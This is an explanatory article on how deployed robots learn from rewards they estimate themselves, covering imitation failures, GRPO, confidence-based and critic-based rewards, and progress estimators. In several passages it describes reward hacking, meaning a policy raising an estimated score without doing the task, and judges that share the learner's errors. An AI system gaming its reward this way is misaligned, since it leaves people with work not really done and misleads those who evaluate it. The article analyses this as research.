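# How Deployed Robots Learn from Rewards They Estimate Themselves

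## Robots that must learn without being told whether they succeeded

Reinforcement learning from self-generated rewards is a way to improve a robot after it has left the laboratory. The robot attempts a task, a model scores the attempt from the robot's own camera images and sensor readings, and a training algorithm makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The robot needs this score because in a workplace or home, usually nobody tells it whether it completed the task. Most research on the method dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it was done only in simulation.

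### Policies trained by imitation

A *policy* is the model that chooses the robot's actions. At each time step it receives an observation, usually camera images and the positions of the robot's joints and gripper, and outputs the next action or a short sequence of actions. A *rollout* is one recorded attempt at a task, and its *horizon* is the maximum number of steps it can take.

Many current policies are *vision-language-action (VLA) models*. Developers start with a vision-language model already trained on large collections of images and text, then train it further to turn camera images and a written instruction ("put the soup in the basket") into robot actions. Some models represent movements as discrete symbols and predict them much as a language model predicts words. Others generate a stretch of continuous motion at once.

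The further training normally works by imitation. A person steers the robot through the task, and the algorithm raises the probability that the model assigns to the person's actions. Researchers call this behavioural cloning or supervised fine-tuning. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss for one time step as −log p(aₜ | oₜ, g), where aₜ is the demonstrated action, oₜ the observation and g the goal. This loss measures how well the model matches the person's actions in situations the person reached, regardless of whether the task succeeded. A model can match those actions very well and still have no useful response to a situation that its own actions lead to.

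In simulated pick-and-place tasks, *EVOLVE-VLA* (Bai, Gao and Shou, 2025) recorded a cloned policy that failed to pick up its object but moved to the basket anyway. *FoRe* (Peng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same behaviour in newer VLA models and suggests two causes. First, the arm's position matches the stage of the task in successful demonstrations, so a policy may use that position to decide when to start carrying, whether or not the gripper holds anything. Second, demonstrations that run smoothly from start to finish contain hardly any examples of retrying. Adding a force sensor and a separately trained retry policy raised one model's success rate in a simulated suction-gripper benchmark from 69.2% to 87.6%. This result is consistent with both explanations but does not distinguish between them.

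Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the same weakness more severely in *LIBERO-PRO*. They took VLA models that scored above 90% on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, and changed the scenes. When they removed the target bottle, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. It also made nearly the same movements when they replaced the instruction with meaningless letters. For two of the three models, success dropped to zero when the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position.

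Imitation errors compound because a cloned policy's mistakes carry it into situations that no demonstration covers, where its next action is likely to be worse. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the standard bound. If a policy picks the wrong action with probability ε at each of H steps, its expected shortfall against the demonstrator can grow as εH², so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the shortfall.

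### Two rules for learning from outcomes

Reinforcement learning trains on consequences. After an action, or at the end of a rollout, the policy receives a *reward*, a number that is meant to be higher when things went better. The *return* at a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step onward, usually with later rewards discounted:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later adds about 0.35 to the return. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, so how useful that policy is depends on whether the reward matches what people wanted done.

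REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992, weights each action by the return that followed it. In the version that Ghasemipour and colleagues ran on robots, the loss for one time step is

−c · Rₜ · log p(aₜ | oₜ, g)

where aₜ is now the action that the policy itself took and c is a small constant, 0.05 in their experiments. Set beside the imitation loss, the only new thing is the weight. A positive return makes the action more probable, a negative return makes it less probable, and a large return does either more strongly. Nobody has to know what the right action would have been. The price is that an action which merely happened to come before a success gets the same credit as one that brought it about, and it takes many rollouts to average such accidents out.

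Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares whole attempts with each other. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to train a language model on mathematics problems, with 64 sampled answers to each question; Bai and colleagues apply it to groups of rollouts of the same robot task. Each rollout i gets one reward Rᵢ, and the algorithm turns it into an *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

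GRPO then weights every action in the rollout by that same advantage. It also limits how far one batch of data can move the policy, by removing the incentive to change an action's probability further once it has changed by more than a set ratio. This limit does not affect whether the policy moves in the right direction.

For example, four rollouts of "put the soup in the basket" might receive rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.5, and their standard deviation is about 0.255 when computed by dividing by the number of rollouts, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Rollout A, with a reward of 0.9, gets an advantage of +1.57 and becomes more likely. Rollout D, in which the robot missed the grasp and moved to the basket empty-handed, has a reward of 0.2 and gets an advantage of −1.18.

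Suppose the scoring model makes one mistake. In rollout D, the arm ends up over the basket, as it would after a success, and the model gives the rollout a score of 1.0.

| Rollout | Correct reward | Advantage | Reward with one false score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +1.57 | 0.9 | +0.78 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.78 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.39 | 0.4 | −1.18 |
| D (missed grasp) | 0.2 | −1.18 | 1.0 | +1.18 |

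Training now reinforces the failed attempt most, including the steps where the gripper closed on nothing and the arm moved on anyway. The false score also changes the weights of rollouts that the model scored correctly. A's weight is halved, and B, which had been neutral, is now discouraged. Under plain REINFORCE, the false score would have distorted only the weights in rollout D, because no other rollout's return depends on it.

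Dividing by the standard deviation also makes small differences in reward count as much as large ones, which matters when rewards are estimates. Rewards of 0.520, 0.500, 0.495 and 0.485 produce exactly the same advantages as 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. If four attempts were equally good and the scoring model's errors made up the whole difference, GRPO would train on those errors as strongly as on real differences. But when every attempt in a group receives the same score, each score equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from that group, as Peng and colleagues note of their own pass-or-fail reward. A weak policy that fails every time therefore learns nothing from such a reward, which is one reason to use graded scores.

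VLA researchers use both rules. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists one training method based on a variant of REINFORCE and two based on variants of GRPO. For a deployed robot, the harder problem is how to obtain Rᵢ.

### Oracle rewards and why they run out

An *oracle reward* is a reward taken from the true outcome. It usually comes from a simulator, a purpose-built sensor or a person.

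A simulator stores the position of every object, so a few lines of code can check whether the soup is in the basket. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) contrasts this with settings that have no added instruments, where the robot must get its reward from its own sensor readings. A policy can practise against the simulator's success check during training, but a robot deployed in a real kitchen has no stored object positions on which to run that check.

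Sensors can recover part of that information. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a door-opening project that used an inertial sensor to measure the angle of the door and its handle, and a walking project that used motion capture to measure a four-legged robot's speed. Peng and colleagues' retry training uses a force reading in a similar way. The arm lifts after each retry, and the reward is 1 if the measured load stays above the empty-gripper level and 0 otherwise. These signals are trustworthy because they are narrow. A load on the gripper shows that the robot is holding something, but not whether it is the object named in the instruction. Each new task also needs its own device or hand-built vision program, which Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, saw as defeating the purpose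 of learning directly from images.

People can judge nearly any task by looking at it, but labelling takes a lot of work. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) say that this labour, along with brittle hand-written reward functions, has kept reinforcement learning from wider use on physical robots. Singh and colleagues needed much less labelling. Their robot learned to place books and drape cloth in one to four hours of practice, with labels for only a tiny fraction of the states it visited. But someone still had to be there to provide the labels, and a robot that works all day in many places would need someone there all day.

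### What counts as a self-generated reward

A *self-generated reward* is one that a model computes from the robot's own observations during learning, with no oracle. The model typically receives the instruction and images from the rollout and returns a number, often an estimate of how far the task has progressed. The definition covers only the learning phase and the source of the score.

A robot that estimates its own rewards can still depend on human data. The reward model of Ghasemipour and colleagues learned from the same kind of demonstrations as their policy. VLAC, the model that scores rollouts for Bai and colleagues, was already trained on large robot-manipulation datasets. In *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026), a study of training data for reward models, people graded robot attempts and human videos on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Human judgment goes into such a model beforehand,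 so the robot can learn without a person judging each new attempt.

Robots that estimate their own rewards may still rely on a person to supervise them, even when a paper calls their practice "autonomous". In the experiments of Ghasemipour and colleagues, one operator watched several robots and could end an episode by hand, for instance when a work station had got into a bad state. The reward still counts as self-generated because the operator's stop didn't tell the robot whether it had succeeded.

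The score can come from a network separate from the policy, as it does with VLAC. Ghasemipour and colleagues use a frozen copy of their model from the end of the imitation stage, so the reward stays fixed while the policy changes. *Trust Your Instincts* (2026) instead takes its signal from the policy itself. Its reward builds on the average log-probability of the actions in a rollout, based on evidence that symbol-predicting VLA models tend to succeed more often when they assign their actions high probability. The empty-handed trip to the basket is a reason to treat this signal with care, since a policy may well assign high probability to a habit it learned from its demonstrations.

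All these scores are estimates, and a policy that trains on an estimate may learn to raise it without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that scores that are accurate on existing recordings may be unreliable once training leads the policy into new situations.

### Other ways to adapt after deployment

Learning from a self-generated reward during deployment is one kind of *test-time training*, which means updating a deployed model's parameters on data from its environment. Papers differ on whether the term covers reinforcement learning. *TTT-VLA* (2026) treats the two as separate lines of work, while Bai and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as test-time training. Some test-time training involves no reward. *VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adapts a VLA model by having it predict what the cameras will show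 after an action, and keeps an update only if later observations support it. *TTT in VLA Models* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for updating a small set of weights during a task so that they serve as the model's memory.

A robot can also adapt by imitating new demonstrations. The best-known procedure, DAgger, lets the policy act, asks an expert for the right action in each situation the policy reached, and trains on the answers. This helps with the missed grasp because the expert can show what to do with an empty gripper. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) states that DAgger makes imitation error grow linearly with task length instead of quadratically. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no such gain exists in the worst case. The two results are compatible because the gain depends on tasks in which the robot can recover from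 a single mistake. DAgger needs an available expert, and it learns from corrected actions rather than from scores, as reinforcement learning does.

A third approach leaves the parameters unchanged and gives the policy past experience as input. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) trains an add-on module on sequences of episodes ordered from worse to better, so that it learns how behaviour should change in response to feedback. During deployment the module keeps a memory of earlier observations, actions and rewards and uses it to adjust the next action. In one test, a physical arm was told to put a power adapter "into the plate", but not whether the green or the yellow plate was correct. Over 44 runs, the success rate rose once the policy had received the reward from its first episode. On twelve simulated tasks the method averaged 63.4%, against 50.9% for the unadapted model and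 60.0% for the same model after GRPO training. The advantage over GRPO came from tasks in the training set; on six unseen tasks, VLRLA scored 60.6% and GRPO 60.8%.

Shi and colleagues argue for keeping parameters fixed because collecting enough data to update them takes tens of minutes to hours and considerable human effort. Their approach does not itself judge the robot's results. The rewards in VLRLA's memory come from outside, so a robot would have none to store if nobody told it whether it had succeeded. *Retrieve-then-Steer* (2026) has a frozen VLA model reuse stored segments of successful behaviour, which also requires some way to decide first which segments were successful.

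## Where a robot can get a reward signal from

A robot can compute its own reward from several sources, some more closely tied to its policy than others. The closest is the probability that the policy assigns to its own actions, followed by the policy's internal features and then an extra output trained together with the policy. The more distant sources are separate models, either one trained to score robot tasks or a general vision-language model that rates a video of the attempt.

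The distance between the policy and the scoring model matters because models that share parts or training data tend to share errors. Suppose a policy picks up tomato sauce instead of soup because its image encoder produces nearly the same features for both cans. A scoring model with the same encoder will probably score the attempt as a success, and training will then reinforce the mistake. A scoring model with a different encoder and different training data also makes mistakes, but it is less likely to make them on the attempts that the policy gets wrong. A *false positive* is a failed or unfinished attempt that scores as a success or as progress.

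### The policy's confidence in its own actions

A policy that represents movements as discrete symbols outputs a probability for each symbol it could choose, so a measure of confidence comes almost free. T²VLA, the method in *Trust Your Instincts*, averages the log-probabilities of the actions in a rollout of T steps:

c = (1/T) Σ log p(aₜ | oₜ, g)

A plain sum would favour short rollouts. A hundred steps at −0.10 add up to −10 and three hundred at −0.05 add up to −15, so the shorter rollout would score higher even though the policy was more confident at every step of the longer one. The measure needs no training data beyond the policy's own, so it mostly reflects how familiar a movement is from the demonstrations.

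In 2,000 simulated LIBERO rollouts of OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA model that predicts symbols, rollouts with higher confidence succeeded more often. The pattern also held for a second model, StarVLA, and for a version of OpenVLA-OFT that succeeded only about 17% of the time.

A policy's confidence ranks attempts better than it estimates their probability of success. Zollo and Zemel tracked confidence through simulated tasks in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). For OpenVLA, the gap in confidence between successful and failed attempts was widest about halfway through and closed near the end. A policy can still assign a high probability to its next movement after an irreversible mistake. Averaging confidence over all steps so far separated successes from failures better, but the averages were still far too high as estimates of the probability of success. Near the end of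 the task, even the least confident group of attempts had high average confidence, though almost none of them succeeded.

*Trust Your Instincts* tests the average log-probability itself as the reward. On LIBERO-Long, the suite of multi-step tasks, success rose from 86.5% to about 90% by epoch 60 and then fell to 84–85%. The paper attributes the fall to GRPO discouraging successful rollouts that were less confident than other successful ones. A simpler risk is that a policy can raise its average log-probability by becoming more certain of whatever it already does.

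T²VLA therefore uses confidence only to choose examples, and rewards rollouts for resembling them. The paper calls these examples expert demonstrations, but they are the robot's own attempts. From each group of eight rollouts of a task, the method selects the most confident one as the "local expert". It also stores the five most confident local experts from training so far. It then compares the movements in every rollout with both, using dynamic time warping. This technique matches the points of two paths in order but lets one point match several, so the same movement at two speeds counts as similar. If D is the total distance between matched points and L the length of the longer path, the similarity is

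S = 1 / (1 + D/L)

and the reward is

R = w · S(local expert) + (1 − w) · S(most similar stored expert)

The weight w rises from 0 to 1 as the local expert's confidence goes from the lowest to the highest value in the store. T²VLA subtracts a penalty for drifting from the initial policy and trains with GRPO.

The gains were large, all of them in simulation:

| Policy and tasks | Success before | Success after |
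|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, average of four LIBERO suites | 91.0% | 97.2% |
| π₀, same suites | 57.7% | 81.9% |
| π₀.₅, same suites | 77.1% | 85.1% |
| GR00T, LIBERO-Object | 58.6% | 98.8% |
| GR00T, LIBERO-Spatial | 41.4% | 60.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, five two-armed tasks (RoboTwin 2.0) | 37.8% | 59.1% |
| π₀, closing a drawer (RoboCasa) | 75.0% | 87.5% |

For comparison, a method trained on the simulator's own success check reached 99.1% on the LIBERO suites. The π models and GR00T generate continuous motion and have no symbol probabilities, so T²VLA uses a likelihood computed from the steps they take to refine a movement. In 2,000 GR00T rollouts, the attempts T²VLA selected as experts succeeded 96% of the time, compared with about 64% for all attempts.

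The result depends on how the method combines the two kinds of expert. With w fixed at 0.5, or with abrupt switches between 0 and 1, training collapsed within 100 epochs. The researchers could see this because the simulator provided true success rates, which a deployed robot would not have.

### When the policy is confidently wrong

The reward reinforces the wrong behavior when the most confident rollout is a failure. *Trust Your Instincts* tested T²VLA on policies trained on a single demonstration. The method raised success by 20 to 24 percentage points on three LIBERO suites but lowered it from 17.3% to 11.0% on LIBERO-Long. In one recorded group of eight rollouts, the most confident one stopped early and received the maximum reward of 1.0, while two that got further received less. According to the paper, the weak policy was confident in the familiar early stages of the task and uncertain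 about the later ones, so a rollout that never left the early stages had the highest average confidence.

This happened even though confidence and success were still correlated on that suite at about the same success rate. A correlation over thousands of rollouts does not guarantee that the most confident rollout in a group of eight is a success. If each rollout independently had a 17.3% chance of success, about 22% of groups would contain no successes, and the local expert in those groups would be a failure.

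A policy with a strong wrong habit, like the LIBERO-PRO policies that grasped at an absent bottle, would be harder still. Suppose someone moves the bottle, and seven of eight attempts go to the old position while one happens to reach the bottle. The most confident attempt will probably be one of the seven. If those seven are about equally similar to it, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of +0.38 and gives the only success −2.65, however small the gap in similarity. Training would then make the successful attempt less likely. *Trust Your Instincts* reports no test of this kind.

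The similarity score also compares only the robot's actions, not what happens to the objects. A robot that misses the soup and carries nothing to the basket can follow almost the same path as one that succeeds. The method therefore has to use confidence to distinguish the two when it selects the expert, because the reward can hardly distinguish them afterward.

### The policy's internal features

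A policy's network computes many intermediate numbers, called features, between image and action. These can hold information about the outcome that the actions don't show. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of OpenVLA's simulated camera image with a black rectangle, and success fell from 57% to 17%. They then tested how well two signals picked out the steps just before a failure, using AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a random pre-failure step above a random other step. The first signal, how much the chosen action varied under small changes to the image, scored 0.496, no better than guessing. The second, a linear classifier trained on the features, scored 0.972, but that score is inflated because the training and test attempts shared their tasks, starting positions and random seed. When the disturbance was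 a shifted camera image instead, the classifier scored 0.689.

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) tested a failure predictor on 95 held-out rollouts from a set of 500 simulated OpenVLA rollouts, and it scored about 0.8. They also estimated when each failing attempt became unrecoverable by restoring saved simulator states and letting the policy continue from them. The predictor scored 0.71 before that point. At a threshold that caught 88% of failures in time, it also raised an alarm in 64% of successful attempts. A stricter threshold cut this to 14% but caught only 33% of failures. They suggest features as a possible reward signal but did not train a policy on them. A reward with these error rates would often penalize successful attempts.

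One detector may work for many tasks. *SAFE* (2025) found that when a VLA model was failing, its features fell into the same region whatever the task. But a detector usually has to be trained on attempts that a person or another system has already labelled. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), for example, uses a success or failure label for every rollout. Reinforcement learning also changes the policy and can change what its features mean, so a detector fitted beforehand may misclassify attempts afterwards.

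Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, propose a design that avoids both problems. It keeps a frozen copy of the policy's image encoder and uses it to turn the last image of each successful demonstration into a feature vector of length 1. These vectors form a reference bank for the task. After a new attempt, the system computes the vector z of the final image, takes the average squared distance d(z) to the k nearest references, and sets

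score = exp(−d(z)/τ)

where τ controls how quickly the score falls. With τ = 0.1, a distance of 0.02 gives a score of 0.82 and a distance of 0.2 gives 0.14. An optional rule takes the lowest score over the last few images, so that a brief resemblance to success earns little.

So far, the group has tested only the policy that this reward is meant to improve. An industrial arm learned from 245 demonstrations to put a small green cube into a container. It succeeded in 28 of 50 physical trials (56%). The most common fault, in 8 of the 22 failures, was that the gripper did not centre on the cube.

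The researchers have not yet measured whether the score separates successes from failures, and no robot has learned from it. They plan to leave the VLA model unchanged, use the score to train a small controller that corrects the model's movements, and compare it with the same controller trained on human verdicts. People who don't know the scores would judge the outcomes. The target is to accept at least 90% of real successes and at most 2% of failures.

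The effect of a 2% false-positive rate depends on how often the policy succeeds. At a 56% success rate, fewer than 2 in 100 accepted attempts would be failures. At a 5% success rate, about 30 in 100 would be, because nearly all the policy's attempts fail and each failure could be a false positive.

Two weaknesses of the design should be tested first. First, the reference bank contains only successes, so it has no examples that show which visual differences matter. A small cube takes up little of the picture, and a vector averaged over the whole image might change more when the lighting changes than when the cube is missing. Second, the encoder is the policy's own, so if it barely distinguishes two objects, the robot may pick the wrong one and then score the result as correct. Schaffer and colleagues plan to include test cases with wrong objects, cubes beside the container and cubes still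 in the gripper.

### An extra output trained with the policy

Developers can train a VLA model to predict something besides actions, such as steps-to-go, the number of time steps left until the goal. Ghasemipour and colleagues turned this prediction into a reward. The extra output, or *head*, usually learns from the same demonstrations as the policy and shares much of its network. It can add information, since the next action doesn't specify how much time remains. But if no demonstration shows an empty gripper moving toward the basket, both the policy and the head may treat that situation as normal progress.

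Another possible head predicts a future camera image. *Test-Time Training for Visual Foresight Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) works with models that predict the image they should reach and then choose an action based on it. Its method, T³VF, waits four steps and compares the prediction with the image the camera recorded, so nobody has to label anything. It uses the difference as a training loss and adjusts only a small set of inputs to the network.

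A large difference can mean that the model predicted the wrong image, or that it predicted a sensible image and then acted badly. Park and colleagues point out that the size of the difference doesn't show which happened. As a partial remedy, T³VF has the model generate five candidate actions at each step and learn from that step only if they agree closely compared with recent steps. On LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with alterations to features such as cameras, lighting and layouts, average success rose from 49.3% to 52.1% for a model already trained on such alterations, and from 39.8% to 40.3% for a model trained only on the original LIBERO.

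T³VF improves a prediction, whereas a reward has to measure how good an outcome was. A small error between the predicted image and the camera image can still be weak evidence of progress, because a model trained on successful demonstrations will often predict an image that is a step closer to the goal.

The evidence is weak because failures can be predictable too. A robot that stands still can predict its next image almost perfectly, and so can one that moves an empty gripper towards the basket, if the model predicts that the gripper will be empty. Even when the model wrongly predicts a can in the gripper, the can may fill so little of the image that the error stays small. T³VF's updates make this worse because they train the model to predict whatever happened, so after enough missed grasps it would predict missed grasps well.

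A large prediction error can also accompany a good result, as when an object unexpectedly slides into the right place. Schaffer and colleagues mention curiosity methods, which reward prediction error because it leads a robot to explore. A robot can therefore be rewarded for either high or low prediction error, but neither measures success.

### A separate pretrained critic

A critic is a model that scores the policy's behaviour. VLAC, the critic that Bai and colleagues use, takes camera images and the instruction and estimates how far a task has advanced. It had broader training than the policy, so it doesn't necessarily share a habit that the policy picked up from a few demonstrations. Changes to the policy's parameters also don't affect how VLAC scores the same behaviour.

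On standard LIBERO tasks, this independence brought no visible advantage. *Trust Your Instincts* lists an average success rate of 95.8% for Bai and colleagues' method and 97.2% for T²VLA. On long tasks, the two methods raised the success rate by 8.6 and 8.8 percentage points, respectively. But these policies already succeeded on most attempts, so their most confident attempts were usually good examples. A separate critic should help more when the policy is confidently wrong, which these averages do not test.

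Even when the critic is a separate model, it can share some of the policy's errors. If the arm blocks the camera's view of the gripper, the policy and the critic lack the same information. A critic may also mistake an arm over the basket for success because the two nearly always occurred together in its training recordings. Bai and colleagues describe the individual estimates as noisy and smooth them before training. Smoothing reduces random errors but doesn't correct a mistake the critic makes every time.

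### A general vision-language model as judge

The most distant source of reward is a general model that never learned to control the robot. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) gets its rewards from Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. The agent works in video games and generated 3D worlds, using screen images as input and a keyboard and mouse to act. It has not controlled a physical robot.

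One copy of Gemini proposes tasks that the agent can probably achieve from its current position. Another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The scoring rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. Before training, the researchers adjusted the rubric until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of paired attempts. The agent trains on its own scored attempts.

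The main trial took place in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on. The initial agent scored at least 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After repeated rounds of practice, it scored at least 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. The agent also practised in urban scenes generated by Google DeepMind's Genie 3, where it improved on nearly every training task, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in generated natural scenes, where it had not practised.

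These scores came from the same Gemini-based model that supplied the training rewards, so part of the gain could be behaviour that raises the score without completing the task better. The comparison with human players has the same problem, because Gemini scored them too. The trial needed *independent evaluation*, a measurement of outcomes that the learning system neither trains on nor can change. Progress in the game was closer to such a measurement. The researchers instructed the agent by hand to work through ASKA's technology tree, the sequence of things a player can build. After self-improvement, it got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour. This is good evidence of real learning, though it does not show how often Gemini's scores were wrong.

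The judge and the agent may also misread the same object or instruction, because the agent is itself a smaller Gemini model with further training on gameplay. The task-setting model uses the judge's scores to find weak skills, so if the judge wrongly scores a skill as mastered, the agent may get less practice at it.

### The sources compared

The table lists the human input each source needs even if nobody scores the robot's attempts during learning. Image-prediction error has its own row because people might mistake it for a reward.

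| Source | Human input it still needs | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in actions | Enough demonstrations that the policy's most confident attempts usually succeed | Favours a familiar movement that fails or stops early |
| Internal features | Labelled outcomes for a detector, or successful demonstrations for a reference bank | Misses differences that the policy's own encoder does not represent |
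| Steps-to-go head | Demonstrations that continue to the goal | Reports progress in failures that no demonstration covered |
| Image-prediction error | Demonstrations from which the model learns to predict images | Is small whenever a failure is predictable |
| Separate critic | Large collections of robot recordings, in some cases with human grades | Gives noisy scores, and high ones to attempts that look finished |
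| General vision-language model | A scoring rubric and human comparisons for adjusting it | Repeatedly rewards whatever the model or rubric mistakes for success |

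## What a progress estimator predicts and how it is trained

A *progress estimator* is a learned model that predicts how far a task has advanced, or how much it advanced between two images. Researchers use the word "progress" for several quantities, which match during a smooth demonstration but differ when something goes wrong, as often happens while a robot is still learning.

### Four quantities called progress

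Suppose a robot has to put a can of soup in a basket. In a smooth demonstration of 100 time steps, the gripper holds the can by step 40, reaches the basket by step 80 and releases the can by step 100. In one rollout, the robot drops the can halfway to the basket, and at step 65 the can is lying on the table. By step 95 the robot is carrying it again from where it fell, and it finishes at step 135.

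| Moment | Elapsed share of the recording | Expected steps-to-go | Share of subtasks completed | Change since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 60, carrying the can | 44% | 40 | 50% | |
| Step 65, can on the table | 48% | 70 | 0% | −0.75 |
| Step 95, carrying it again | 70% | 40 | 50% | +0.43 |
| Step 135, can in the basket | 100% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |

Elapsed share is the easiest quantity to train a model to predict. Each frame of a successful recording gets a *label*, the number that the model should learn to output for that image, which is the frame's position divided by the recording's length. If this rollout served as a demonstration, its labels would keep rising through the drop. If all the demonstrations ran smoothly, the training data would include no examples of a drop. The arm's position would then suggest 60%, the can on the table would suggest less than 40%, and the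 model would have no examples from which to learn which cue to follow.

The steps-to-go label is the number of steps from a frame to the end of its recording. Within one recording, it only counts down. But the model learns an average over many recordings, and if some of them contain drops, images of a can on the table will have an average label of about 70 steps and images of a can in the gripper about 40. The prediction can then jump back up after a drop. With the same averaging, predicted elapsed share falls only from about 60% to 48%, because a drop makes a recording longer and so shrinks every label in it. Steps-to-go also depends on who is acting, since a demonstrator may need 30 steps to recover the can, while a policy that never retries will not finish.

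Labeling the share of subtasks completed requires someone to mark where each subtask begins and ends. Here the subtasks are picking up the can, carrying it and releasing it, so a robot halfway through the carry has finished one and a half of three. The fall to 0% assumes that a completed subtask can become incomplete again. Under a rule that never lowers the count, the label would stay at 33% or higher. The 0% label also doesn't reflect that the can now lies closer to the basket than it did at the start.

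A signed-change model compares two images instead of scoring one. The last column gives the change as a fraction of the steps that remained before the change, so going from 40 steps left to 70 gives −30/40. Comparing step 60 directly with step 95 correctly gives zero, because the can is back where it was at step 60.

### Comparing two images

VLAC, the critic in Bai and colleagues' method, predicts signed change. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on more than 3,000 hours of video of people and about 1,200 hours of robot recordings. They assume that every recording shows a successful and efficient attempt, so a later frame always counts as further along. For frames i and i + Δt of a recording with T frames, the label is

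c = Δt / (T − i)

The rule is the same when Δt is negative. Going from frame 20 to frame 80 of a 100-frame recording gives 60/80, or +0.75. Going from frame 80 back to frame 20 gives −60/20, or −3. A value of −3 looks odd for what the paper calls a percentage of progress, but it fits the formula that turns the changes back into a running total:

v(new) = v(old) + c · (1 − v(old))

Applying a change of −3 to a total of 0.8 gives 0.2, the correct value for frame 20. The rule is undefined for a pair that starts at the last frame, because T − i is zero there.

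Zhai and colleagues label a pair zero if less than 1% of the picture differs between its two frames, which keeps pauses from counting as progress. In 5% of samples, they also swap in the description of another task and set the label to zero, so that the model has to use the description. They include each pair in reverse order too, and add two neighbouring frames, about 0.2 seconds apart, in both orders. VLAC also learns to judge whether the task is done. Frames from the first 80% of a recording are labelled "no" and frames from the last 5% "yes". Those in between get no label because it is hard to say exactly when a task was finished.

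All of VLAC's negative labels therefore come from recordings of successful attempts played in reverse. When a recording of a robot carrying a can is reversed, the can moves back to its starting place in the closed gripper and never slips out and rolls away. Whether VLAC scores a real drop correctly therefore depends on how well it generalises.

The estimates were good enough to train a physical arm on four tasks, including unfolding a mat and scooping rice. The policy started from nearly 100 demonstrations and initially succeeded about 30% of the time. Within 200 practice episodes, using VLAC's rewards and no human guidance, its success rate rose to between 80% and 100%. Each task was tested in only ten trials, so one trial changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

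### Putting frames in order

The usual test of a progress estimator is whether its outputs put the frames of a successful video in the right order. This test comes from Generative Value Learning (GVL), a method Ma and colleagues introduced in 2024. GVL involves no training. It gives a general vision-language model the frames of a video in shuffled order, and the model returns a progress value for each. GVL shuffles the frames because a model that received them in order could simply output rising numbers.

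The test score, *value-order correlation* (VOC), is the correlation between the predicted values and the true order of the frames. It is 1 for a perfect order, around 0 for no relation and −1 for a complete reversal. In Zhai and colleagues' comparison, GVL with Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.51 on Bridge and −0.01 on DROID, two large collections of robot recordings. VLAC scored 0.97 and 0.92, helped by training on other recordings from both collections. On RH20T, which it had not trained on, VLAC scored only 0.17, but this rose to 0.64 when it also received one example video of the task.

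VOC is normally computed on successful videos, so a high score is little evidence of how a model handles failures. Zhai and colleagues therefore tested VLAC on RoboFAC, a dataset that contains both successes and failures. When VLAC was given an example video, its VOC was 0.83 on the successes and 0.41 on the failures. VOC should be lower on failures, since progress should not rise steadily through a failed attempt. But the estimated progress can rise and fall during a failed attempt, which lowers VOC, and still end on a high value.

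### Making failures out of successes

Collections of demonstrations contain few failures, so developers create artificial ones. ReWiND, a small progress model from 2025, is trained on successful videos with part of the footage played backwards. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same technique and describes how it works. A clip might run from frame 1 to frame 8 of a ten-frame video and then back to frame 4. Its labels rise from 0.1 to 0.8 and then fall to 0.4, so the model learns that progress can be lost. Like VLAC's reversed pairs, these clips never show some failures, such as a missed grasp.

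Lee and colleagues create examples of partial progress and failure by pairing existing videos with new instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove shows partial progress when paired with "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot did move the pepper, but complete failure when paired with "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos short to create attempts that stop before the goal. Language models write the new instructions and check that each score fits its video.

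Their RoboReward models score a whole attempt from 1 to 5 by its final state:

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the task |
| 2 | A small change that is not enough |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | Only one minor requirement missing |
| 5 | All requirements met |

On this rubric, the robot that drops the soup and recovers it gets a 5, the same score as one that never dropped it. Lee and colleagues chose graded scores after a test on three simulated tasks, in which policies learned faster from a learned progress score than from a learned yes-or-no judgment. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale.

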